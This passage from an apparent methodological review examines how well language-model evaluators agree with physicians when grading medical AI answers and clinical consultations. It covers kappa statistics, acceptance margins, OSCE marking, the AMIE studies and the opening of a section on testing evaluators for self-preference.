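A fixed cut-off, such as a kappa of 0.70, is convenient but ignores how hard the task is. The German study solves this problem by comparing each physician in turn with a consensus of the others. The average agreement shows how well a competent person does on these particular answers.

The physicians' average was 0.709 (95% confidence interval 0.668 to 0.746), and the best evaluator, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 (0.619 to 0.754). These intervals overlap, but Philipp and colleagues state that overlap doesn't establish equivalence. The interval for GPT-5.4 Mini also overlaps with the physicians', even though its kappa was only 0.616. Overlap is more likely in a small study because the intervals are wide.

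In a better test, researchers set a margin before they see the results, which is the largest shortfall from a physician they would accept. They then calculate the difference between the evaluator and the physicians, with a confidence interval, and accept the evaluator only if the whole interval excludes any shortfall larger than the margin. For Gemini 3 Flash the difference is −0.015. Treating the two intervals as independent gives a rough range from −0.09 to +0.06, though the real range is probably narrower because both figures come from the same 200 questions. On the rough range, the evaluator would pass with a margin of 0.10 and fail with a margin of 0.05, so anyone who chose the margin after seeing the results could decide whether the evaluator passed.

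Such tests are still uncommon in medicine. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood et al., 2026) calls for margins fixed in advance and cites one study that ran such a test. In that study, a jury of models checked facts in clinical summaries. Its agreement with a panel of physicians (a kappa of about 0.81) was statistically no worse than that of a single human evaluator.

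The margin should apply to missed failures as well as overall agreement, and estimating the rate of missed failures precisely requires many bad answers. Evaluator A caught 2 of 10 bad answers, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

### Confidence intervals that respect the cases

One case often supplies many verdicts. If the evaluator misreads a reply, it may get several criteria wrong at once, so 1,000 verdicts from 100 cases provide less information than 1,000 verdicts from separate cases. A confidence interval calculated as if the verdicts were independent is too narrow.

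The usual remedy is to resample by case. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,296 verdicts from 159 cases. They drew 159 cases at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They kept every verdict for each case drawn, recalculated the agreement, and repeated the process 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling cases, and a different panel of physicians could shift the result further.

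Collaco and colleagues did not resample this way, although their 1,285 conversations came from only 112 patients. They acknowledge that their interval for raw agreement, 91.7% to 94.5%, may be too narrow. If the judge's errors within one patient had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide, or roughly 91% to 95%. That would hardly change the conclusion here, but failing to resample this way could matter a great deal in a study with fewer patients.

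### One acceptance rule in practice

Zhao and colleagues published their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, in November 2026 with an explicit acceptance rule for the evaluator. The benchmark is in Chinese, and each criterion that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a guideline or similar source. The rule counts agreement as acceptable if the evaluator meets either of two conditions:

1. Its macro F1 is no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' macro F1 scores.
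2. Its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' mean.

The evaluator, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.930 (0.915 to 0.945) against the majority vote of three physicians. The physicians averaged 0.904, so the evaluator met the first condition. The comparison is fairer than most because Zhao and colleagues measured each physician against the other two and added a fourth where those two disagreed, so the evaluator and each physician were compared with a majority among three other people.

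The rule is lenient. With three physicians, the lower quartile lies between the weakest and the middle one. The second condition gets easier to meet as the sample shrinks. An evaluator that scored 0.80 on a few cases, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.92, would pass.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with a left-out person into a formal test of whether a model can replace human raters. Applied to physicians, it works like this:

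1. Leave out one physician. For each answer, check whether the evaluator or the left-out physician matches the remaining physicians better. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate the share of answers on which the evaluator did at least as well, and the same share for the physician. The evaluator beats the physician if its share is significantly higher than the physician's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the evaluator is to use.
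3. Repeat this for every physician, with a statistical correction for running several tests at once.
4. Accept the evaluator if it beats at least half of the physicians. A high-stakes use can require more.

Averaging the evaluator's shares from the second step also gives a score for comparing evaluators. The test needs only a modest number of examples. Calderon and colleagues found that closed models such as GPT-4o could sometimes replace people.

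For medical safety, the allowance is a serious weakness. Suppose the other physicians all agree that 10 of 100 answers are bad, and the left-out physician matches them on 95. An evaluator that passes every answer matches them on 90. An allowance of 0.2 more than covers this 5-point gap, so the evaluator would count as beating the physician without catching a single bad answer. Running the test separately on the answers that physicians failed, with a much smaller allowance, would prevent this.

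### Favourable results

Croxford and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, used language models to score summaries of patients' electronic records, each drawn from several documents. The modelsScored the summaries with PDSQI-9, a validated form on which clinicians rate nine qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The best-performing model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818 (0.772 to 0.854) with human evaluators. The median difference between its scores and theirs was zero.

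This is a strong result, but a median of zero is compatible with large errors on a minority of summaries. Some of o3-mini's lead may also be luck, because it was the best of many combinations. Croxford and colleagues also tried other models, examples in the prompt, extra training and teams of models. The reasoning models did best overall, ahead of models trained for the task. Genovese and colleagues note that examples in the prompt made some judges worse, including GPT-4o.

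Collaco and colleagues tested a judge on real conversations in which patients at two Mayo Clinic sites asked an AI assistant about preparing for surgery or recovering from it. Two physicians independently sorted each conversation into one of four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion. The judge applied the same scheme as a sequence of decisions and was given approved clinical guidance. The researchers refined the judge's instructions on 132 invented questions, then kept the instructions fixed.

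The judge and the physicians chose the same category in 93.1% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.852. Evaluator A's raw agreement is almost the same, but this judge is far better. It caught 322 of the 357 responses that physicians considered wrong, or 90%. It failed 50 responses that physicians accepted and passed 35 that they rejected. These 85 errors mostly cancelled out, so its overall pass rate was only about one percentage point below the physicians'. In half of the 50 false alarms, the judge found the response too vague, for example about timing.

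The judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Physicians checked every verdict, so any errors they shared would have counted against the judge, but the results may not apply to an assistant built on another model.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, validated the judge for VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. They simulated 90 conversations, and three clinicians rated each one on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters:

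α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Clinicians agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.77, and GPT-4o as judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The second figure is higher partly because a consensus has fewer outlying ratings than an individual clinician does. When Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o to the clinicians as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. That is still a good result, though most of the authors and all of the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company behind the study.

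The judges' results on harmful behaviour are less reassuring. Clinicians gave 106 consensus ratings of "high potential for harm". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha of the four judges tested (0.82) but caught the fewest of these ratings, 82 (77%). GPT-5.2 had a lower alpha (0.78) but caught 90 (85%). The difference in ratings caught could be due to chance, but choosing a judge by alpha alone would have meant picking the one that missed the most.

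### Mixed results

In the October 2026 version of MedQADE, the German benchmark from Philipp and colleagues, only Gemini 3 Flash came close to the physicians. The other eight evaluators had kappas between 0.327 and 0.616. The researchers ran the models on their lowest reasoning settings, and several of the models were small, so these figures probably understate what stronger evaluators could do.

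Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, used questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five models and six clinicians used 11 criteria to score answers written by people and by AI. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent to a human evaluator on only four criteria, and combining several judges raised that to five. GPT-5 was consistently too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient, so a candidate's score would have depended heavily on which of the two graded it. The judges did considerably worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.

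MedHELM, a collection of medical tests by Bedi and colleagues (2026), uses a jury of several models. The jury's ICC with clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the 0.43 that clinicians reached with one another. Both figures are low, so the difference does not show that the jury outperforms clinicians in any useful sense. Either the clinicians understood the criteria differently or the answers were too similar in quality to rank. A jury's combined score also contains less random noise than one clinician's.

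### Narrow tasks and explicit criteria

The favourable studies gave the evaluator a narrow task and detailed instructions. Collaco and colleagues attribute their result partly to this. Their judge checked whether a question was in scope, compared the response with approved guidance, and followed written rules for borderline cases, so it didn't have to decide what makes a good answer. In Rwanda, by contrast, the judges had to apply criteria from a general framework for medical answers to health care in an unfamiliar setting.

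Comparing studies is weak evidence, because they used different measures, answers and physicians. Two studies that used the same judge, gpt-oss-120b, provide a better clue. Zhao and colleagues had physicians split every compound requirement until each criterion described a single behaviour that was either present or absent. The judge did at least as well as the physicians. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had the judge score second opinions on difficult hospital cases from 0 to 3. One criterion, the quality of the final conclusion, combined clarity, agreement with the known diagnosis, use of evidence and handling of uncertainty, and the judge's scores on it were off by 1.67 points on average. Picking one of the four scores at random would give an average error of at most 1.5.

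That comparison is also imperfect, because the cases differed and the 1.67 may include a penalty for answers the judge failed to score. The reported averages are consistent with fewer than ten physician ratings per criterion, so the exact figure is rough. But the direction of the difference is what one would expect, since a judge that must weigh four qualities against one another has many more ways to differ from a physician.

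Narrow tasks can still produce disagreement. Each MedQADE question has one gap to fill, and the evaluators could see the official answer, but agreement was only moderate among physicians and evaluators alike. The rubric largely left raters to decide whether an answer was complete and precise enough. The sample also included many answers that didn't match the official wording, which are the hardest to mark.

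An evaluator's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. A hospital that has validated an evaluator on discharge summaries needs a new check before using it on advice about chest pain.

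### One criterion at a time

Even within one test, a single agreement figure for all criteria can be badly misleading. For example, physicians might grade many answers on two criteria, marking 95% of them "met" on the first ("Uses polite language") and 95% "not met" on the second ("Asks about every current medication").

An evaluator could ignore the answers completely, and always return "met" for the first criterion and "not met" for the second. It would agree with the physicians 95% of the time. Over the two criteria together, both sides return "met" half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and

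κ = (0.95 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.90

This is an excellent kappa for an evaluator that hasn't read anything. Calculated for each criterion separately, its kappa is zero.

The VERA-MH validation, for example, pooled criteria in this way. Clinicians found a seriously harmful failure in 1.5% of ratings for detecting possible risk and in more than half of those for confirming it. These differences between dimensions probably account for some of the overall alpha of 0.81 between the evaluator and the clinicians, and for some of the 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. Comparing the two is therefore still informative, but neither shows how well anyone judged a particular dimension.

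Zhao and colleagues did break their results down, into six stages of clinical reasoning. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Stage | Evaluator | Physicians (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing clinical calculations | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying relevant information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| Matching the case to evidence | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Making recommendations | 0.873 | 0.809 |
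| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |

The evaluator and the physicians both did best on calculations, which have a right answer, and worst on applying evidence to a patient. Physicians' disagreement limits how well an evaluator can do on the harder stages. Zhao and colleagues warn against concluding that the evaluator is better than physicians from its lead on the two evidence stages, because the criteria for those stages were ambiguous and few answers met the criteria for matching evidence.

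The evaluator did worse than the physicians at only one stage, identifying critical errors. The interval for its score there runs from 0.825 to 0.970, so the difference could be due to chance. But mistakes at this stage affect scores the most, because a single critical error reduces a candidate's score for the whole case to zero. The overall figure of 0.930 doesn't reflect the evaluator's weaker result at this stage or the stage's greater effect on scores.

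The validation also covered only one candidate model's answers to cases built from real laboratory reports. The same evaluator marked the benchmark's standardised scenarios, which supply 49% of all available points, but nobody compared those marks with physicians' marks.

Checking each criterion separately takes more data. If 10% of a test's 200 answers fail a given criterion, there are only about 20 failures for estimating how often the evaluator misses one. When physicians' time is short, it makes sense to collect extra failures for the criteria where a miss could hurt someone and accept rougher estimates for the rest. This method doesn't work for a rubric with thousands of criteria that each apply to a single case, as most of HealthBench's do. The closest alternative is to group similar criteria, such as those about emergency referral, and validate the evaluator on each group.

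### Consistency is no proof of validity

Developers can measure an evaluator's consistency without physicians by running it several times on the same answers. Consistency is usually high. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's ratings had an alpha of 0.98 over five runs, and the least consistent of the four judges reached 0.92. Yet every judge missed at least 15% of the clinicians' ratings of serious harm.

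Norman and colleagues found a more extreme case. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge they tested, with a reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it was also the most biased by the order of the answers. They showed it each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench its kappa was 0.289. Part of its consistency came from this bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

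Poor consistency does count against an evaluator. If it grades the same answer "met" on Monday and "not met" on Tuesday, at least one verdict is wrong, unless either is defensible. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs, with the model's randomness set to zero and stored responses switched off so that each run is a fresh attempt. This check is easy enough to do before asking physicians for any time, and an evaluator that fails it isn't ready for their review.

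## Testing the evaluator against clinical examinations

For decades, medical schools have marked consultations in practical examinations that give every candidate the same case and use written marking criteria. An evaluator can mark past students again, or it can mark AI systems that have taken a similar examination in front of specialists. Using past students is easier because examiners have already marked them. Marking AI systems is closer to the evaluator's real work, but few studies have compared an evaluator's marks for these systems with marks that physicians gave independently.

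### How an OSCE works

The usual practical examination is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which dates from 1975. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard format. Candidates move through a series of stations, often 8 to 12. At each one they meet a standardised patient, an actor trained to present the same symptoms and history to every candidate. They have a fixed time to complete a set task, such as taking a history or making a diagnosis. A trained examiner watches and fills in a marking sheet.

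Marking sheets use checklists, global ratings or both. A checklist item is a single action the candidate did or didn't do, such as asking when the symptoms began. *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs* (Huang, Bourgeade and Illina, 2026) reports that French stations last 7 to 10 minutes and typically have about 20 such items. A global rating is a judgement of quality on a scale. Tu and colleagues took several from PACES, the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills, which the Royal College of Physicians in the UK uses to examine doctors. On "maintaining patient welfare", a 5 means the candidate was respectful and kept the patient comfortable and safe, while a 1 means the candidate caused discomfort and put the patient at risk.

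*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the gold standard for assessing clinical competence in training. Every candidate faces the same patient, and the examiners know the diagnosis and the marking criteria beforehand. Candidates also have to gather information themselves. A patient with chest pain, for example, might mention pain in his left arm only if asked. HealthBench instead gives a system a conversation and marks its next reply.

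### How far examiners disagree

A single examiner's mark is not a gold standard, even though the examination format may be. In *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (Takahashi, 2026), five clinical instructors marked the same seven interviews. The interviewers ranged from medical students to experienced physicians, and all questioned the same simulated patient, a young man with weak legs. The instructors used 25 items of the Master Interview Rating Scale, which covers skills such as organisation and empathy, for a maximum of 125 points. They had attended a preparatory webinar and discussed sample transcripts.

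The intraclass correlation for a single instructor's marks was only 0.38. The five marks for one interview had a standard deviation of about 8 points, while the average marks for the seven interviews had a standard deviation of 6.8. A candidate's score therefore depended at least as much on who marked the interview as on how good it was.

Averaging the five instructors raised the figure to 0.75. This matters for testing an evaluator, because errors in the reference marks limit how well even a perfect evaluator can do. Its correlation with the reference can be no higher than about the square root of the reference's reliability, which is

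√0.38 = 0.62 for one instructor

√0.75 = 0.87 for the average of five

An archive with only one examiner's mark per student is therefore a poor reference for global ratings, however many students it contains. Several examiners need to re-mark at least some of the performances.

The result also depends on whether the person marking took part in the conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical consultations, with real patients in a primary care clinic. Clinicians who assessed the 98 conversations tended to give more favourable ratings than the patients did on the criteria that both groups rated. Nagda and colleagues found a similar pattern with actors. Clinicians rated AMIE at 82% for empathy and human physicians at 71%, but the actors' empathy ratings for the two did not differ significantly.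 So an evaluator that agrees with clinicians about empathy may not agree with patients.

### Marking students from transcripts

In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on ten recorded OSCE interviews. Experts at the University of Connecticut had agreed on 174 scores from 1 to 5 for these interviews, using the same interview scale. The models read transcripts and marked one item at a time.

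On average, the models matched the experts' score exactly 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 20% for scores picked at random. They came within one point on 67% to 87% of scores. They put 75% to 88% on the correct side of the line between 2 and 3, which the researchers treated as the threshold for proficiency.

An evaluator could do well on the two more lenient measures without reading a transcript. If it gave every student a 4, it would be within one point of the experts, and on the correct side of the proficiency line, exactly when they gave a 3, 4 or 5. If 80% of the experts' scores were in that range, it would reach 80% on both measures. Exact agreement is the most informative of the three figures here, and it was low. GPT-4o was also very consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98 over five runs, so its errors were mostly the same each time.

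Some of the mismatch may come from the instructions. The scale describes only scores of 1, 3 and 5, and the researchers wrote their own descriptions of 2 and 4 for the models. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are also long out of date. They did worst at grading items such as avoiding jargon and agreeing on a shared plan, and better at grading whether the student had checked information with the patient.

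Takahashi tested two newer models, GPT-5 Pro and o1 Pro, on the seven interviews that the five instructors had marked. GPT-5 Pro's average score was 53.2, almost the same as the instructors' 53.7. Individual scores differed much more, with 95% limits of agreement of roughly 10 points in either direction. GPT-5 Pro gave one attending physician 67.8, compared with the instructors' 58.8, and the other 49.2, compared with their 56.4. The instructors' averages for the seven people ranged only from 47 to 65, so errors of this size can easily change how they rank.

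Takahashi reports a correlation of 0.87 between GPT-5 Pro and the instructors. This figure appears to compare the scale's 25 items, not the seven interviews. It can be high because the evaluator and the instructors both give low marks on the difficult items, even if the evaluator can't distinguish a good interview from a bad one. The correlation is 0.83 when calculated from the seven people's average scores. That is close to the ceiling of 0.87, but with only seven interviews the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.97, which is too wide to be a basis for choosing an evaluator.

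The paper also concludes that the models were more reliable than the instructors, but it bases this on figures that measure different kinds of agreement. GPT-5 Pro's intraclass correlation of 0.82 measures agreement between five runs of the same model, while the instructors' 0.38 measures agreement between five different people. A fair comparison would have one instructor mark each interview five times, or use five different models.

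A checklist gave a much better result in South Korea. *Development and Prospective Validation of CPX-MATE* describes software that transcribes a consultation and marks it against 45 items. Sixty senior medical students used it during an emergency medicine placement between November 2025 and January 2026. Its agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.916 with both a professor who marked in real time and a resident who marked from video. AC1 is similar to kappa but stays high when most verdicts are the same.

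If each item was either done or not done, an AC1 of 0.916 means that raw agreement was between about 92% and 96%. The same AC1 could come with a considerably lower kappa, for example about 0.62 if students did 90% of the items. The result is still encouraging evidence that a language model can mark specific actions from a recording. Interview scales require broader judgements, on which trained people disagree too.

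### Marking students on film

*Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as evaluators of students' practical skills at a Turkish university. Researchers filmed 196 students, each performing one of four tasks. One examiner marked each student live, and two more marked the recordings. The models received the recordings and the same checklists as the examiners, which gave 2 points for a complete step, 1 for a hesitant or incomplete step and 0 for a missing one.

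| Skill | Students | Examiners' average | AI average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intramuscular injection | 43 | 25.25 | 28.23 |
| Tying a square knot | 58 | 10.44 | 16.07 |
| Basic life support | 47 | 16.48 | 17.05 |
| Urinary catheterisation | 48 | 27.02 | 26.68 |

The injection checklist had 15 steps, for a maximum of 30 points. Examiners took off nearly 5 points on average, and the models took off less than 2. The models' marks also varied less from student to student. This is more likely a fault, although the researchers see potential for standardisation in it. If the models' marks were 3 points too high for every student, subtracting 3 would correct them. But marks bunched near the maximum don't distinguish students who left out steps from those who didn't, and subtracting points can't restore that information.

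The catheterisation averages nearly matched, but the models and examiners differed considerably on individual steps, so some errors must have cancelled out. They agreed more on steps an observer could see than on those the student had to say aloud, such as explaining the procedure.

The set-up may also have introduced errors. The researchers uploaded the students' films one after another, changing only a short prompt that gave the student's name. Earlier marks could therefore influence later ones, and the evaluator does not need a name. Starting a new session for each student and identifying them only by number avoids both problems.

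### When AMIE marked its own consultations

The best-known early attempt to automate the marking of AI consultations came from Google in 2024. Tu and colleagues ran a remote OSCE with 149 scenarios. In each, a patient actor held two text-chat consultations in random order, one with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, without being told which was which. A specialist then marked both. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 criteria.

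The researchers also wanted a cheaper substitute for the specialists, so they had AMIE mark the 298 dialogues on four PACES criteria. The procedure had two steps:

1. AMIE received several dialogues with a human rating for each. It listed what was good and bad in each one and explained the rating.
2. The researchers put five of these dialogues and explanations into a new prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5. AMIE then rated a new dialogue in the same way.

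To check AMIE's ratings, the researchers paired the consultations that AMIE and a physician held with the same actor. They counted how often AMIE's ratings put the two consultations in the same order as a specialist's ratings, including ties. For 139 pairs, a second specialist had also rated both consultations. AMIE predicted the first specialist's order about as well as the second specialist did.

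Comparing the evaluator with a second specialist was sensible, and many later studies have done less. But every pair contained one of AMIE's own consultations, and specialists usually preferred it. Suppose the specialist prefers AMIE in 70 of 100 pairs, sees no difference in 20 and prefers the physician in 10. An evaluator that always puts AMIE first agrees with the specialist on 70 pairs. If a second specialist agrees on 65, this evaluator looks as good as a specialist, although it can only recognise its own consultation. Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with random guessing in the same proportions as the specialists' preferences, but in this example such guessing would agree on only 54 pairs.

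The same data would support a better test. Let *E* be the evaluator's average rating and *S* the specialists' average rating, calculated separately for AI and human consultations:

extra leniency towards AI = (*E*(AI) − *S*(AI)) − (*E*(human) − *S*(human))

If the evaluator gives AMIE 4.5 where specialists give 4.2, and gives physicians 3.8 where specialists give 3.9, the bias is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 points in AMIE's favour. An evaluator with this bias can still put most pairs in the right order.

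During its training, AMIE also played the doctor, the patient, the moderator who ended the conversation, and a critic who suggested improvements. AMIE then rated 1,142 of these simulated dialogues before and after the criticism, and the revised versions scored higher on average. The revisions may have been better or only closer to what AMIE scores highly. Specialists' ratings of a sample would have helped to tell which.

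Diagnoses were easier to mark because each scenario had an answer key. A separate Google model, Med-PaLM 2, decided whether each diagnosis on a candidate's list matched the key. Its overall results resembled the specialists', but the specialists' marks showed a significant lead for AMIE at every list length, while Med-PaLM 2's showed one only when the list included at least the top three diagnoses. An evaluator can therefore reproduce the overall trend and still change the conclusion about the first diagnosis, which matters most.

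### What later AMIE studies did

Google's later studies returned to using physicians as graders for their main results. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), patients could also send photographs and heart tracings. Specialists graded AMIE and the physicians using the transcripts, each candidate's written conclusions and the correct answers for the scenario.

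In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) recruited 19 independent physicians to mark 60 scenarios. In this version AMIE took the history, and a supervising physician approved any advice. Automatic raters had narrower tasks, mainly checking whether the diagnosis matched the answer key and how many of the recommended next steps the plan included. By their ratings, AMIE listed the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for physicians and 63.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same restrictions. The independent physicians also rated AMIE's diagnoses higher. The automatic checks still required some judgement, but far less than rating a whole conversation.

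Nagda and colleagues used an automatic rater more widely, but only during development and in a pilot. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models on which the video version of AMIE runs, marked 120 pilot consultations over 20 scenarios, using a 20-point checklist for each scenario. For the main study, 20 physicians marked consultations from 100 new scenarios with checklists of the same form. These are the scores for video consultations:

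| | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, pilot (Gemini marks) | 79.7% | 68.9% |
| Overall, main study (physicians mark) | 83% | 68% |
| Treatment planning, pilot (Gemini marks) | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Treatment planning, main study (physicians mark) | 79% | 67% |

The overall scores are similar, but AMIE was behind on treatment planning in the pilot and well ahead in the main study. Differences between the scenarios could account for this, since the pilot was small and its confidence intervals were wide. The rater could also have marked treatment plans differently from the physicians. No physician marked the pilot consultations, so the figures can't show which explanation is right. Nagda and colleagues used automatic scores mainly to see whether changes improved the system, and write that these scores can't replace studies with independent clinical evaluators.

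### Did the clinicians mark, or only review?

MedSP1000 is the largest collection of examination cases for AI. Liang, Qiu and colleagues built it for *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (2026), using MedEdPORTAL, a public library of peer-reviewed teaching materials. They collected 1,073 articles on standardised patients and simulations, then removed those that depended on images or could not work as text. This left 613 articles, many with several scenarios, which produced 1,638 cases with 24,602 criteria.

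An AI agent running on GPT-5.5 divided the material for each case into four packets. One introduces the case to the candidate, which is the model being tested, one is the patient's script, one holds test results and later events, and one contains the grading criteria. The agent copied the original text and deleted whatever each role shouldn't see, which reduces the risk of invented details. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, plays the patient and supplies the results. When the case ends, an evaluator reads the whole record and decides whether the candidate met each criterion. The best candidate, GPT-5.5, met 60.4% of the criteria.

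Twelve clinicians checked the system on 100 completed runs, two per run. They rated six aspects on a five-level scale. Five aspects concerned the simulation, such as whether the patient's replies suited the situation, and the sixth was whether the evaluator's verdicts agreed with human judgement. The clinicians gave a 4 or a 5 in 97.7% of all ratings.

This suggests that the clinicians reviewed the evaluator's verdicts rather than marking independently. They rated how correct the evaluator had been over a whole run, and the published result is that rating. If each clinician had independently marked every criterion "met" or "not met", those marks would have given an agreement rate, a kappa and a count of the failures the evaluator missed. The clinicians may also have deferred to the verdicts they could see. The 97.7% combines ratings for all six aspects, so good ratings for the patient's dialogue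 raise it too.

An evaluator can receive a high rating and still make errors that matter. A case has 15 criteria on average, so one wrong verdict changes its score by almost 7 percentage points. A clinician might well give a 4 or 5 to an evaluator that got 14 out of 15 right. But the four best candidates on MedSP1000 are only 5.7 points apart, so an evaluator that made one error per case in favour of one of them and none for the others could reverse their order. The cases can also be used to test for self-preference, because models from several families have completed them.

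Huang and colleagues used even less human input in their study of French OSCEs. Recordings of real French examinations are confidential, so GPT-4o wrote 20 dialogues from the materials of ten training stations. For half of the dialogues, the researchers altered some criteria so that the simulated student would make mistakes. GPT-4o also wrote the reference verdicts for the 179 criteria in each half, and the researchers, who were not clinicians, reviewed and corrected them. The best evaluators agreed with these verdicts about 90% of the time.

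This figure is almost meaningless on the unaltered dialogues, where students failed only 10.6% of the criteria and an evaluator that always returned "met" would score 89.4%. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 90.5%. On the altered dialogues, students failed 39.7% of the criteria, so the same strategy would score only 60.3%. Qwen3-32B again reached 90.5% with its best settings, so its verdicts clearly depended on the text. But the score measures agreement with GPT-4o's judgments of dialogues that GPT-4o had written. Only two transcripts came from real training sessions, with a teacher playing the doctor.

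The study's most useful result is that GPT-4o's verdicts depended on how the instructions were worded. When it labelled the same dialogues repeatedly with the same prompt, its verdicts agreed with a kappa of about 0.9. When the researchers changed "strictly evaluate" to a more relaxed phrase, agreement between the two sets of verdicts fell to 0.66. Under the relaxed standard, a student passes "Inquires about smoking frequency" if the patient volunteers the number of cigarettes, whereas the strict standard requires the student to ask about it or acknowledge it. Human examiners face the same choice, so the people who build a reference standard need to write down which rule applies and give the evaluator the same one.

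### From marking students to marking AI

An evaluator that marks students well can follow a consultation and apply a checklist, but for several reasons it may not mark AI candidates as well.

AI systems make different mistakes from students, who forget questions, hesitate and run out of time. Teachers write checklists with those failings in mind. In one MedSP1000 stroke case, GPT-5.5 did nearly everything right but gave 20 mg of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, when the first dose should have been 10 mg. The evaluator could catch this because the rubric specified the dose. An invented test result is harder to catch because a checklist of required actions doesn't cover it. Tu and colleagues had specialists highlight invented statements as a separate task. An evaluator also needs to be told to do this, and tested on how well it does it.

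AI systems also write more than physicians. AMIE used far more words in the 2024 study, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge this may have influenced the specialists' ratings. If specialists and an evaluator both favour long replies, they will agree with each other and both be wrong. On MedSP1000, most models met more criteria in longer encounters. Liang and colleagues attribute this to more thorough questioning, which is plausible because a candidate has to ask about something to get credit for it. An evaluator that wrongly gave more credit to longer records would produce the same pattern. Independent marks on short and long encounters would show which explanation is right.

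Grading from transcripts affects students and AI systems differently. Geathers and colleagues could not assess pacing or body language from transcripts, and Takahashi left both out. Some disagreement with examiners who watched the student is therefore unavoidable, but it is weak evidence of how the evaluator would mark a text chat, where the transcript contains everything the patient saw. An evaluator could thus do better on chatbots than on students. This advantage disappears when the AI candidate uses video. In one of AMIE's video consultations, a patient moved the left knee when the right one was the problem, and AMIE didn't notice. An evaluator with only a transcript would probably not have noticed either.

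Checklists reward thoroughness, which is perhaps the most serious difficulty. In an examination, the time limit restrains this, because a student who asks about everything won't finish. MedSP1000 sets no maximum number of turns, and its score is the share of criteria met, with no deduction for unnecessary questions. A system could ask the man with pressure in his chest fifteen questions about his diet, his job and his family's illnesses before mentioning an ambulance, and still get nearly every mark for history-taking. A good physician would stop after two or three questions and tell him to call an ambulance.

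Even with a time limit, it can be unclear whether thoroughness helps the patient. Nagda and colleagues found that, in consultations of about the same length, AMIE scored 72% for guiding patients through physical examinations by video, while physicians scored 39%. They say more research is needed to show whether these examinations are clinically necessary and worth the effort. A checklist can account for this by including time-dependent criteria, such as "Tells him to call emergency services within the first three replies", and a global rating of whether the consultation suited the patient's problem.

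Student marks are therefore best for screening out poor evaluators with little effort. An evaluator that misses steps examiners could plainly hear or read is unlikely to do better on AI consultations. One that passes still needs to be tested on AI candidates from several model families, alongside human physicians who see the same patients, to reveal any extra leniency towards AI. At least two examiners should mark every criterion before seeing the evaluator's verdicts. Takahashi's instructors took about ten minutes per transcript. At that rate, two examiners could mark 100 consultations in about 34 hours of combined work, which is modest for a benchmark the size of MedSP1000.

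## Testing whether the evaluator favours its own answers

Evaluators often grade answers written by the model they run on. AMIE rated its own consultations, for example. If such an evaluator gives its own model the highest scores, it may be biased, or the model may have written the best answers. A test for self-preference has to distinguish bias from better answers.

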